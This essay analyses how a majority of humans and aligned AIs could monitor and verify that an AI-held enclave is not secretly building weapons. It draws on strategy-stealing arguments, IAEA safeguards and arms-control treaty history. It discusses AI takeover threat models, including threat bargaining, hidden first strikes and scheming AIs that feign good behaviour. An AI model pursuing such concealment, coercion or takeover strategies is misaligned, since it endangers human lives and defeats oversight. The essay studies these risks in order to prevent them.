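# Detecting Covert Weapons Development in a Territory Controlled by an Unaligned AI

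## Why the majority would need to know what a small AI-held territory is building

Governments have long wanted to know whether rivals are building weapons in secret, and during the nuclear age they have developed treaties, instruments and inspectorates to find out. The same problem could arise with an AI in place of the rival state. Suppose an AI whose aims differ from those of the people around it gains control of a small territory, the *enclave*, which has its own industry and computers and which outsiders may enter only with the AI's consent. The *majority* is the humans and the AIs working for them, who together control most of the world's resources. An AI is *aligned* if it tries to do what the humans it answers to want, and *unaligned* otherwise.

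*Monitoring* means collecting information about what another party does, for example from satellites, electricity meters or inspectors. *Verification* means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping to an agreed limit. A majority could monitor an enclave without an agreement, but it could not verify compliance until the two sides had agreed on a limit.

No AI holds an enclave today. The record of secret weapons programmes covers human governments, so applying its lessons to an AI requires an argument that they carry over. The first question, though, is why a majority with nearly all the world's resources should care what happens in a small enclave.

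### The case for not worrying

In 2019, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote the best-known version of this case, in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will then serve purposes humans like. Christiano took the reasoning from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which contains a proof for a simple class of games.

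In these games, each player picks an action and then receives a share of a prize. The shares may also depend on some fact about the environment that nobody knows in advance. The games have two key properties. They are unit-sum, meaning that no share is negative and the shares always add up to one, so players can compete for the prize but can never shrink it. They are also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions they also swap shares, so a player's identity doesn't affect its share.

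If 99 players form a coalition against a single outsider, each of the 99 can independently choose its action with the same probabilities the outsider uses. By symmetry, all hundred players then expect the same share, and since the shares add up to one, the outsider expects one hundredth of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, for any whole number k above 1. Taylor proves this by splitting the large coalition into k − 1 groups the size of the small one and having each group imitate the small coalition.

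The theorem guarantees only a proportional share. A reader of the post pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two thirds can get no more than half. In other games a majority can take almost everything. For example, if the prize goes to whoever chose the most popular action, the majority can secretly agree on one action out of a great many, and outsiders will hardly ever guess it. But Taylor doubts that a majority could keep such a secret, because a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Taylor mentions this only in passing, and the post's imitation proof doesn't depend on secrecy. But it matters a good deal for an enclave, because the unaligned AI would probably know more about the majority's plans than the majority knew about the enclave's.

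Christiano needed an assumption to apply this reasoning to the real world, which is not one of these games. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Making money is the easy case, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one, with the profits going into a different account. Christiano never claimed to have a clean argument for the assumption. He treated it as a plausible default and concluded that it is not really true, but close enough to be worth reasoning from.

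Christiano's version of the strategy-stealing argument does not require the majority to observe its rival's strategies. When a commenter asked about strategies that the aligned AI could not observe, Christiano answered that it could search for good strategies by the same procedure as its rival. (Taylor's proof requires more, because the large coalition has to know something of the small one's strategy in order to imitate it.) On Christiano's version, a majority that could match every move the enclave made would have little reason to look inside, but it has to look because there are moves it cannot match.

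### Where weapons break it

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, three of which concern weapons. The rest involve problems such as humans never learning to align AI, or some values being easier to talk people into than others.

One reason is that humans are fragile. Aligned AIs will want to keep humans alive, because humans prefer it and because humans need to be alive to work out what they want. An AI without that goal can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and the majority cannot make the same threat in return because software does not get sick. In the terms of Taylor's theorem, the players are no longer interchangeable. Christiano noted that the asymmetry may also favor the majority, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure of their own. A small enclave with few power plants might be especially vulnerable.

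A small minority could also bargain by threat. If 99% of agents held one set of values and 1% held another, the 1% could threaten to destroy the world unless they got half of it. The 99% could not make the same threat, because they would lose nearly everything they care about if they carried it out. Christiano was unsure how serious this problem was, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

Wei Dai illustrates the point with a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Players A and B compete, and at most one can win. A assigns a value of 3 to its own victory, 2 to B's victory, and 0 to a ruined world in which both lose. B assigns 3 to its own victory and 0 to everything else. A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender. The button gives a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same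 options, but the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

We can solve the game backwards, starting with B's move. If B got the button, it would press it, because pressing has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders on the first move, even though both players have the same options and A gets the button first. A loses because it would rather live in B's world than risk ruin.

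The remaining exception is recklessness. Some productive strategies risk destroying the world, and an actor indifferent to that risk can use them when a careful one cannot. Christiano thought this was a minor problem because it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. He added that this was a contingent fact about technology and that he could easily be wrong. If he is wrong, a monitor has to worry about dangerous work in the enclave even if the AI there has no plan to attack anybody.

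People disagree about how much this damages the assumption. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wei Dai that if people had almost entirely solved alignment, the world would be mostly unit-sum for those who care about long-run resources, with a few notable exceptions. Wei Dai answered that the possibility of a war that destroys resources breaks the condition, even if the war never happens. Wei Dai seems to be right about weapons, since the condition rules out a weapon that could destroy much of the contested resources. Greenblatt did concede that a majority matching its rival might have to take very unpleasant measures to defend itself, such as living in sealed bunkers.

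### Stopping a weapon instead of matching it

Christiano had a further reply, and the case for monitoring grows out of it. A large coalition does not have to copy anything: "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". This is surely the natural thing to say about a territory with 1% of the world's resources. The word "simply" covers three premises, though:

1. The majority notices that the enclave is building a weapon.
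2. It notices while there is still time to do something about it.
3. It is then able and willing to act.

The reply works only if all three conditions hold. To use an invented figure, if each held with a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the majority would stop about 73% of weapons programmes and miss or mishandle the rest.

Whether the majority notices a violation in time depends on how likely it is to detect a violation of a given size and how long the violation can run before it does. In Wei Dai's game, A surrenders because the button exists and B would be willing to use it, even though nobody presses it. A weapon in the enclave could likewise work as a threat as soon as it is ready for use, which may be long before any attack, so the majority would need to detect the violation by then.

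Growth could also bring the deadline forward. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no cleverer than humans could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in total population and resources. An enclave that starts with 1% could grow, and a majority that waited for clear evidence might face a much larger opponent.

The majority's greater wealth also doesn't guarantee that it would know what the enclave is building. Another of Christiano's exceptions is that people care about many things besides the long-run future. If the AI devoted all its resources to gaining influence while humans devoted a tenth of theirs, he would not be surprised to see it end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Similarly, if the enclave put half of its 1% into weapons and the majority put 0.5% of its own resources into monitoring, the two efforts would be about the same size.

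Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, challenges the premise about acting. He argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs would in many scenarios fail to defend the world against bad ones. His reasons include imbalances between offence and defence, people's reluctance to trust even the good AIs, and limits on resources. If Byrnes is right, even perfect detection would not be enough. Early detection would also be more valuable, because a majority that is slow to trust its own AIs and lacks good defences needs more time to respond. It can negotiate, cut off supplies or build protection if it has years of warning, but it may have to use force or submit if it has only days.

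### The hidden first strike

A reader commenting on Christiano's essay objected that the whole framework overlooks the most obvious strategy for a small, hostile party, which is to hide and then wipe out the other side in a single blow. The reader compared this to a duel in which one gunman plans to copy whatever the other does, and the other shoots first. Even with equal reflexes, the copier dies before he can shoot back. The reader thought that in today's conditions, which heavily favour attack, a group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning. The figure had no calculation behind it and is best read as an expression of alarm.

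One point in the replies was that the assumption is that an equally good strategy exists for the majority, not that the majority should wait and imitate. The other was that Christiano had already discussed the relevant problems under fragility, recklessness and people's tendency to care about other things.

The point about existence is logically correct. The majority's equivalent of a surprise attack would be to attack first, as the objector said, but it can do so only if it knows that there is someone to attack. Resources do not change the fact that a hidden group can see the majority without being seen. None of the three exceptions cited in the reply is about concealment, so the objection stands, at least against an adversary whose existence is a secret.

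An enclave is a milder case because the majority knows that it exists, where it is and who runs it. Only the work inside is hidden, so the majority has to search one territory instead of the whole planet. A first strike is also much less attractive, since attacking an enclave on suspicion alone could mean starting a war with a neighbour that had built no weapons. The majority therefore needs evidence that can show the enclave is not building weapons, as well as evidence that can show it is.

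### How an AI could come to hold territory

One route is a bargain of the kind that Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes, in which misaligned AIs are paid to cooperate. A "schemer" is an AI that behaves well on the surface while working towards its own aims. Such an AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes. In return, its developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans could check, with better tools, whether the AI had kept its word. The AI could then spend it for any harmless purpose, such as running copies of itself in a data centre.

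The proposal is for early AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future on their own, and it does not mention land. Redwood Research notes that an offer good enough to keep a more powerful AI from attempting a takeover might have to include a substantial fraction of control over the future, plus something extra because the AI could not be sure that humans would keep their side of the deal. A territory of its own would be one way to give the AI that share. An AI that already held the territory would have less need to trust anyone's promises, but humans would still have to trust the AI to keep its own.

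Legal rights are a second route. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein model humans and human-level AIs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as corporations do. Small, repeated trades would then make peace worth more to both sides than war. A right not to be shut down would not be enough by itself, they argue, because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs grew more capable.

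They do not propose a state for AIs, but an AI that can own things can in principle own land and factories. They also acknowledge that a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless in court, because after a breach no one would be left to bring a suit. An agreement not to build the weapons has much the same weakness, so the majority would have to find out about a breach before the weapons were used.

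The third route does not require anyone to grant the AI territory. An AI could come to run an existing state, perhaps because the government handed over one decision after another until its human officials only approved what the AI had decided. The state would already have borders, an army and a seat at the United Nations.

These routes leave outsiders with different rights to search. If an AI merely owns a factory under some country's law, the police can get a warrant and search it, as they could with any company there. A sovereign state, however, has exclusive authority over its territory, and foreign officials may enter only with its permission, which it can limit or withdraw subject to any agreements it has signed. A bargain or a grant of property would create an enclave only if the majority gave up the right of search along with the land, whereas an AI that took over a state would have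 sovereignty from the start. In either case, the AI could lawfully refuse any inspections it had not agreed to, and the majority would learn very little about what was inside from its refusal.

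## What must be found, how surely and how soon

A monitor can't fully verify a promise to build no secret weapons, because nobody can search every building in a territory at every moment, and finding a workshop empty on Tuesday doesn't show that it was empty on Monday. Before negotiating inspections with an enclave, a majority would have to decide how small a violation it needs to find, how likely it must be to find it, and how quickly, all of which nuclear inspectors have quantified for their own work.

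### The nuclear inspectors' numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. It mostly tracks the material rather than looking for bombs, because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and can be weighed.

The agency counts nuclear material in *significant quantities*. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The agency's 2022 glossary sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg of uranium-235 if it is less enriched. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture.

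*Conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds of either, one to three months from material still in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested every other part of the weapon, and they exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

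The *timeliness goal*, the longest time that may pass between a violation and its detection, roughly follows from this. The agency's 2001 glossary set it at one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for the same materials inside it, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A month is longer than the 7 to 10 days the agency allows for converting metal into weapon parts, so a well-prepared state could finish the parts before the agency was due to detect the violation. As quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the same edition accepted longer detection times in states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material. An enclave run by an unaligned AI would be unlikely to qualify for this exception.

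*Detection probability* is the chance of noticing a violation of a given size within a given time. Inspectors rarely measure everything, so they choose items at random, and the IAEA works out how many they need with the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

N is the number of items in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing the violation, and D is the smallest number of items a violator would have to empty to get the amount in question. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. A violator would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg. The agency commonly works with detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. To reach these probabilities in this store, inspectors would have to measure 11, 32 or 88 containers, respectively.

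If a single container held enough for a weapon, D would be 1, and inspectors would need to measure 180 of the 200 containers to have the same 90% chance of detection. Sampling saves work only when a violator has to disturb several items. The calculation assumes that the instruments always detect an emptied container, so the real probability is somewhat lower.

A monitor can always catch more violations by reacting to weaker signs, but it will then accuse more innocent parties. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm in its statistical tests at about 1%. In 1987 the United States raised a false alarm when it charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" breach of the treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. It dropped the charge in 1990 after taking measurements at the Soviet test site. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister attributes the error to a poor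 correction for the difference in geology between the two countries' test sites. He was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, and he believes politics also played a part.

These methods work best at sites that a state has declared. The IAEA also tries to detect undeclared material anywhere in a state, and it took this task much more seriously after hidden nuclear activities were discovered in some states. The sampling formula can't be used for this, because N is unknown for undeclared workshops. The agency instead lists the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain one significant quantity and sets detection targets for the steps along each route, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. This approach would also work well for an AI, whose intentions outsiders might have no good way to judge.

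### Adequate and effective verification

The IAEA's numbers specify the size of the violation, but not how much cheating a rival can safely miss. American governments had to decide this when they signed treaties with the Soviet Union.

The Carter administration defended the SALT II treaty of 1979, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, by arguing that the United States could verify it *adequately*, meaning that it would notice any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk in time to respond. The Reagan administration demanded *effective* verification, which it presented as a stricter test. Paul Nitze, one of its senior arms negotiators, gave the best-known definition during hearings on the INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. He said verification was effective if the United States would detect the other side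 exceeding the limits "in any militarily significant way" in time to respond effectively and so deny it any benefit from the violation.

The wording of the two tests is nearly the same, but in practice the governments demanded more access under the INF Treaty, which let each side's inspectors into the other's bases. SALT II relied on satellites and other means of watching from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) still describes the American test in terms close to Nitze's. It adds that no set of inspections can remove all doubt, and that whether a doubtful activity matters is ultimately a political judgement.

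People can disagree about what is militarily significant even when they agree on the facts. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty restricting missile defences. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* counted it among the most serious examples of Soviet cheating. Hafemeister agrees that it was a clear violation but thinks it would not have helped significantly in shooting down American missiles.

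He reaches a similar verdict on the INF Treaty. The violations that the American government listed included two missiles found at a base after they should have left it, and launchers parked briefly outside the agreed boundaries of a site. The two missiles were about 0.1% of the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. The 72 undeclared missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria were a more awkward case, though they still came to only about 4% of that total. The United States learned about them only when the East Germans announced that they were destroying theirs.

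Nitze's standard could allow such lapses because both sides had thousands of nuclear weapons. If one side secretly kept 60 warheads on top of a permitted 6,000, it still could not destroy the other's forces before they could retaliate. A cheat would need to hide hundreds of weapons to gain much, and hiding that many is difficult. James Baker, then secretary of state, added in 1992 that monitors should be able to spot patterns of marginal violations, even ones that posed no immediate risk to American security.

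### Why the standard tightens for a small holder

The margin for error shrinks as the permitted number of weapons falls. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) argued, against a treaty that reduced the American and Russian arsenals, that the fewer warheads the United States kept, the more reliable its verification had to be. The argument is sound, though it arguably mattered little for two countries that would each still have well over a thousand deployed warheads. It applies with full force when the permitted number is zero. Sixty hidden warheads would add little to a superpower's arsenal, but they would make an unarmed enclave a nuclear power.

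Proving that a party has no weapons also differs from counting a declared force. Ifft, an arms-control specialist, reports that the United States and Russia have high confidence in their counts of each other's deployed missiles, launchers, warheads and bombers. Each side starts from the other's declaration and checks it. If a party declares no weapons, inspectors have no declared force to check.

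Nitze's wording still works for the enclave, but the size of a militarily significant violation changes. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* suggests weighing, among other things, a party's record of compliance, the risks if it cheats and the difficulty of responding. An unaligned AI might have a bad record or none. If it could threaten mass death with one weapon, the risk would be extreme, and responding would be hard because the majority might not dare to act once the weapon was ready.

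Whether a single weapon would threaten everyone depends on its kind. One nuclear weapon could destroy a city, but the majority would keep nearly all its people and industry. It could still do a great deal to deter an attack on the enclave. North Korea's arsenal is tiny next to the American one, yet it has made an attack on North Korea far less attractive. But a small release of a disease that spreads from person to person could in principle reach every country. The majority therefore needs a separate detection goal for each class of weapon.

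### What each class of weapon leaves to find

The table compares six classes. The nuclear row draws partly on the IAEA's figures. The other entries are rough judgements about whole classes, and the lead times are based on what human organisations could do.

| Class | Smallest dangerous quantity | Industrial footprint | Lead time | Need for visible testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Kilograms of material, enough for one weapon | Large and specialised | Years from scratch; days to months with material in hand | Explosive tests are conspicuous, but a first weapon may not need one |
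| Chemical | Large stocks for war; far less to attack a crowd | Moderate, and similar to civilian chemical plants | Months to years | Little |
| Biological | Potentially a trace, if the agent spreads by itself | Small, and similar to medical laboratories | Very uncertain | Little that outsiders could see |
| Cyber | No minimum, since copies cost almost nothing | Computers the enclave would have anyway | Days to years, depending on the target | None; rehearsals can stay on closed networks |
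| Autonomous drone swarms | Hundreds or thousands of units | Factories similar to those for civilian drones | Months to years | Flight trials, some of them probably outdoors |
| Self-replicating machines (speculative) | One working copy, in theory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Nuclear weapons are the easiest to monitor because they need measurable amounts of a rare material and a large industry to produce it. Even so, the monitor cannot count on a test explosion for warning, since the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design.

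Drone swarms also suit Nitze's standard. A dozen undeclared drones would hardly matter to a majority with most of the world's industry, so a monitor could miss a few and still catch a build-up in time. Chemical weapons are somewhat similar because their effect grows with the amount used. An international inspectorate also already visits chemical plants. Both kinds of weapon are difficult to monitor because the factories that can make them have ordinary civilian uses.

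Counting stops working when a weapon can copy itself. A pathogen can grow from a trace, and software can go from one copy to a million in minutes. The closest equivalent of a significant quantity is then the first working example, so the monitor has to find the research that leads up to it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate whose experience could help. Self-replicating machines would be the most extreme case, but there is no good evidence on how hard they would be to build.

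The lead times are the weakest part of the comparison. An AI might do the design work far faster than people could, but enrichment, cell growth and factory construction would still take time. A wider dispute centres on how much of the work on each weapon is thinking and how much is physical.

### Would advanced AI make such weapons cheap?

Some people expect advanced AI to make mass destruction easier, because the main obstacle to some weapons is a lack of expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had plenty of money but failed with two biological agents, partly because its members did not understand what they were growing. Its nerve gas was too impure to kill on the scale they wanted. A similar group might do far more damage if an AI could supply the missing knowledge. A system trained for medicine or chemistry could have that knowledge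 without anybody intending it, and the cost of training one tends to fall as methods improve.

On this view defence can't keep up, because a defender has to cover every gap against an attacker that can put all its effort into one. Cheap drones already force defenders to spend heavily on shooting them down, and worse technologies may follow. In 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because immune systems might fail to recognise them.

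Sceptics reply that knowledge is only part of what a weapon requires. A nuclear programme would still need enrichment plants however good the advice was, and laboratory work depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from instructions. Defenders could also use AI to find and repair software flaws, spot new diseases early and speed up vaccines. Cryptography is a cheap, widely available technology that favours the defender, and anyone who expects attackers to win everywhere has to explain why it is an exception. Field-by-field assessments tend to rate biology as strongly favouring attackers, cyber as moderately favouring them and physical defence as somewhere in between, but these are informed guesses.

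The history of Aum Shinrikyo supports the pessimists less than it first appears to, because it shows that money without expertise was not enough but leaves open whether expertise would have been. But the pessimists have a strong reply to the point about defence, which is that an attacker needs to win in only one field if winning there is enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, a majority with excellent cyber defences but no defence against an engineered plague would still be in danger.

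Part of this dispute doesn't apply to an enclave, because a capable unaligned AI already has the expertise or can acquire it. The majority therefore shouldn't rely on a lack of expertise to stop it, and would have to watch whatever remains scarce, such as rare materials, specialised equipment and electricity. There are enough of these bottlenecks to make a weapons programme visible if the sceptics are right. But if the pessimists are right about biology, at least one class of weapon has very few, and a monitor that did well against all the others could still miss the weapon that mattered most.

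### How sure is sure enough?

The required detection probability follows from two judgements: how likely an attempt is, and how much risk of missing one the majority will accept. Call the yearly chance of an attempt *a*, the detection probability *p* and the tolerated yearly risk of a missed attempt *r*. The majority needs

a × (1 − p) ≤ r, or p ≥ 1 − r/a.

Suppose the enclave has a 5% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and the majority will tolerate a 0.1% yearly risk that one starts and goes undetected. The majority can then miss at most one programme in fifty (0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02), so its detection probability must be at least 98%.

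The IAEA's "high" level of 90% would leave a yearly risk of 0.5%, five times the limit. It would be just enough if the chance of an attempt were 1% a year, but a 20% chance would require 99.5%. Nobody knows how likely an unaligned AI is to make an attempt, and past human programmes are a poor guide. The limit is also debatable, because a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over fifty years, which many people would find far too high if the weapon could kill most of humanity.

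Reaching 98% with any single method would take a lot of inspection. In the store of 200 containers, inspectors would have to measure 125 if a violator needed four, and 196 if one was enough. The target is easier to reach if a weapons programme has to pass through several stages, each of which inspectors could detect. With three stages and an independent 73% chance of detection at each, the chance of missing all three is 0.27³, or about 2%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an AI good enough to hide one stage is probably good at hiding the others. If the three checks failed together, the overall chance of detection would stay near 73%.

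The majority must also stop the programmes it detects. If it stopped only 95% of them, even perfect detection would leave a yearly risk of 0.25% in this example. To meet the target, the majority would have to respond more reliably or cut the chance of an attempt to at most 2% a year.

The enclave might make fewer attempts if it expected to be caught. The IAEA aims to deter as well as detect, and it expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect, though it regards the effect as essentially impossible to quantify. As a rough illustration, if an AI cared only about its expected gain, a 90% chance of being caught and stopped would deter it unless success were worth more than nine times what it stood to lose. At 98%, success would have to be worth more than 49 times the potential loss. An AI with a prosperous territory and a secure future might well not take that risk, but one that expected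 to lose its territory anyway would have little to lose by trying, and the majority could not count on deterring it even at 98%.

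## Negotiating access without exposing the enclave to attack

A chance of detection near 98% would probably require inspectors inside the enclave, and the enclave can keep them out. Refusal would look like guilt, but an enclave with no weapons would also have a good reason to refuse, because whatever inspectors learned about its power stations, computers and defences would help the majority attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off and argues that it is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

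### When a deal is possible

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by reaching the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they don't, since a state can let inspectors in to show that it is complying. Coe and Vaynman built a model of why a state might refuse inspections.

The model has a monitor and a state that might arm. In each period they divide something worth 1, and each period counts for δ times as much as the one before, so the periods together are worth 1/(1 − δ). The monitor either makes an offer or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state chooses whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor notices it with probability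 τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

Without a deal, the state stays closed and arms itself, and the monitor either tolerates this or responds at some loss to itself. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that the state stays closed because it would do worse in a war if the monitor knew more about it. Hiding its arming is not the reason, since the monitor can predict that anyway.

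A deal saves both sides these costs, and the monitor can use the savings, S, to reward the other state for as long as it sees no arming. The *transparency requirement* is that cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − P)

N is what the state could expect from a conflict once it had its new weapons, and P is what it gets if the monitor catches and punishes it. The right-hand side is the expected gain from an attempt. The left-hand side is the reward the state could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is revealed, either because it succeeds or because the monitor detects it.

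The chance of detection the monitor needs is sensitive to how likely an attempt is to succeed, as an invented example shows. Let δ be 0.9, so that the total value is 10. Suppose that without a deal the monitor would get 7.5 and the other state 2, so a deal would save 0.5. If an attempt costs 0.1, has a 10% chance of success and would raise the state's prospects from 2 to 5, the monitor needs a 31% chance of detecting it in each period. If the chance of success doubled to 20% and nothing else changed, the monitor would need a 97% chance.

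Sometimes satellites and spies can meet the transparency requirement on their own, and the two sides can then make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the state has to open up, and the deal must also meet a *security requirement*:

1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitor could get by attacking while the other state is open to inspection, and C is what the other state gets with no deal. Either side can break the agreement openly. The monitor can attack using what it has learned, and the other state can expel the inspectors and start to arm. A deal has to leave each side at least as well off as breaking it would, so the value of these two options, plus the 1 at stake in the current period, can't exceed the total to be divided. In the example, that total is 10 and M can be at most about 7.8. If inspections raised M to 8, the sum would be 10.17, and no division of 10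 could satisfy both sides.

A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if some level of openness both deters cheating and is safe. If inspections revealed nothing that would help in a war, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. If detection were certain, a state that cheated on a deal would be in the same position as one that armed openly without a deal, so the monitor would risk nothing by signing. A majority might therefore gain more by making its inspections less dangerous to the enclave than by making them more thorough.

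### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties had no inspections and did not need them, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. Governments could turn conscripts and aircraft factories from civilian to military use much more quickly. Inspectors could have checked these. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament closely enough to satisfy even the French, but Britain would not accept such inspections itself. The Admiralty feared that they would show how low its stocks had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

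The superpowers faced the same problem. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union hide less but would also make the United States disclose more. A secret American paper of 1963 concluded that the main Soviet objection to inspections was military, because access to Soviet territory might reveal new targets and improve the Americans' ability to strike Soviet forces. The next year the two sides discussed a freeze on missiles and bombers, and American officials privately decided they could not accept the inspections they were publicly demanding. The SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972 partly because satellites could by then count missile silos and submarines. The negotiators limited those instead of the missiles themselves, which satellites could not count.

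The INF Treaty needed inspections because the missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first asked for access at any time to any place that might be involved in making them. Critics nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The two sides signed only after agreeing on narrower inspections that both thought safe.

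These cases fit the theory well, but other causes were also at work. The Soviet Union was behind in missile numbers in 1964 and would have disliked a freeze regardless of the inspection terms. By 1987 its political leaders had decided that their generals were mostly hiding inefficiency, so some of the danger they had seen in inspections was never real. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that the trade-off arose in some very expensive rivalries but not that it caused the spending.

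Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that rivals accept intrusive monitoring when political upheaval makes them unsure of each other. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat sees no point in a deal, but one that is only 50% sure may take the risk if it can monitor the rival closely. An AI has no elections that could make the majority less sure what to expect from it. A major change to its software might, but the majority would find the change much harder to interpret than an election.

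### Why the enclave is a hard case

The trade-off is worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, and when the monitored state keeps other secrets in the same places. For example, inspectors checking a ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium have to visit a few large plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning the material into bombs.

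Most of these conditions would probably hold in an enclave. The AI might run its factories, its defences and itself on the same computers, so anyone who checked those computers for weapons design would also learn where the AI was. Inspectors in Iraq faced a similar problem in the 1990s, because the palaces they wanted to search were also where Saddam Hussein lived. A map of the enclave's data centres, power plants and cables would also serve as a target list, and a territory with 1% of the world's resources may have few targets. A sensible AI would keep spare copies of itself in hidden vaults, which would look much like secret laboratories to an outsider.

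The majority's strength makes this worse. It would win most wars against the enclave, so M starts high and inspections have little room to raise it. The enclave's best protection may be that the majority doesn't know everything it would have to destroy. Inspecting a large power station that satellites can already see would add little danger, but inspecting small hidden sites, where weapons work is most likely, would add a lot.

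The majority could open its own bases in return. Coe and Vaynman extend their model to a case where both sides can arm and admit inspectors, and find that a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either side. Visits to the majority's bases might reassure the AI that nobody was preparing an attack, but they would also show it where people are easiest to hurt.

### Causes of war that monitoring may not remove

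An inspection agreement might not keep the peace even if both sides complied. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the standard bargaining model of war to AIs and humans. Goldstein also co-wrote the proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts.

In the model, two sides compete for a pot worth 1. The first would win a war with probability p, and the fighting would destroy a fraction d of the pot. The first side can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war, and the second (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace if the first side's share lies between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). This range has width d, so if war destroys anything, some peaceful division is better for both.

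Suppose the majority has a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot. Any deal that gives the majority between 76% and 96% is better for both sides than fighting. But if the enclave believes its own chance is 40% rather than 5%, it will insist on at least 32%. That leaves the majority at most 68%, which is less than the 76% it expects from a war.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. Test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, there are no earlier wars between them to learn from, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. Both also have reasons to bluff. Inspectors could help the majority judge the enclave's strength by counting its drones, but they would reveal almost nothing about that strength if they reported only whether the enclave had broken a rule. The methods that best protect the enclave therefore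 do the least to correct a mistaken estimate. A weak enclave might want to hide its weakness anyway, as Britain did.

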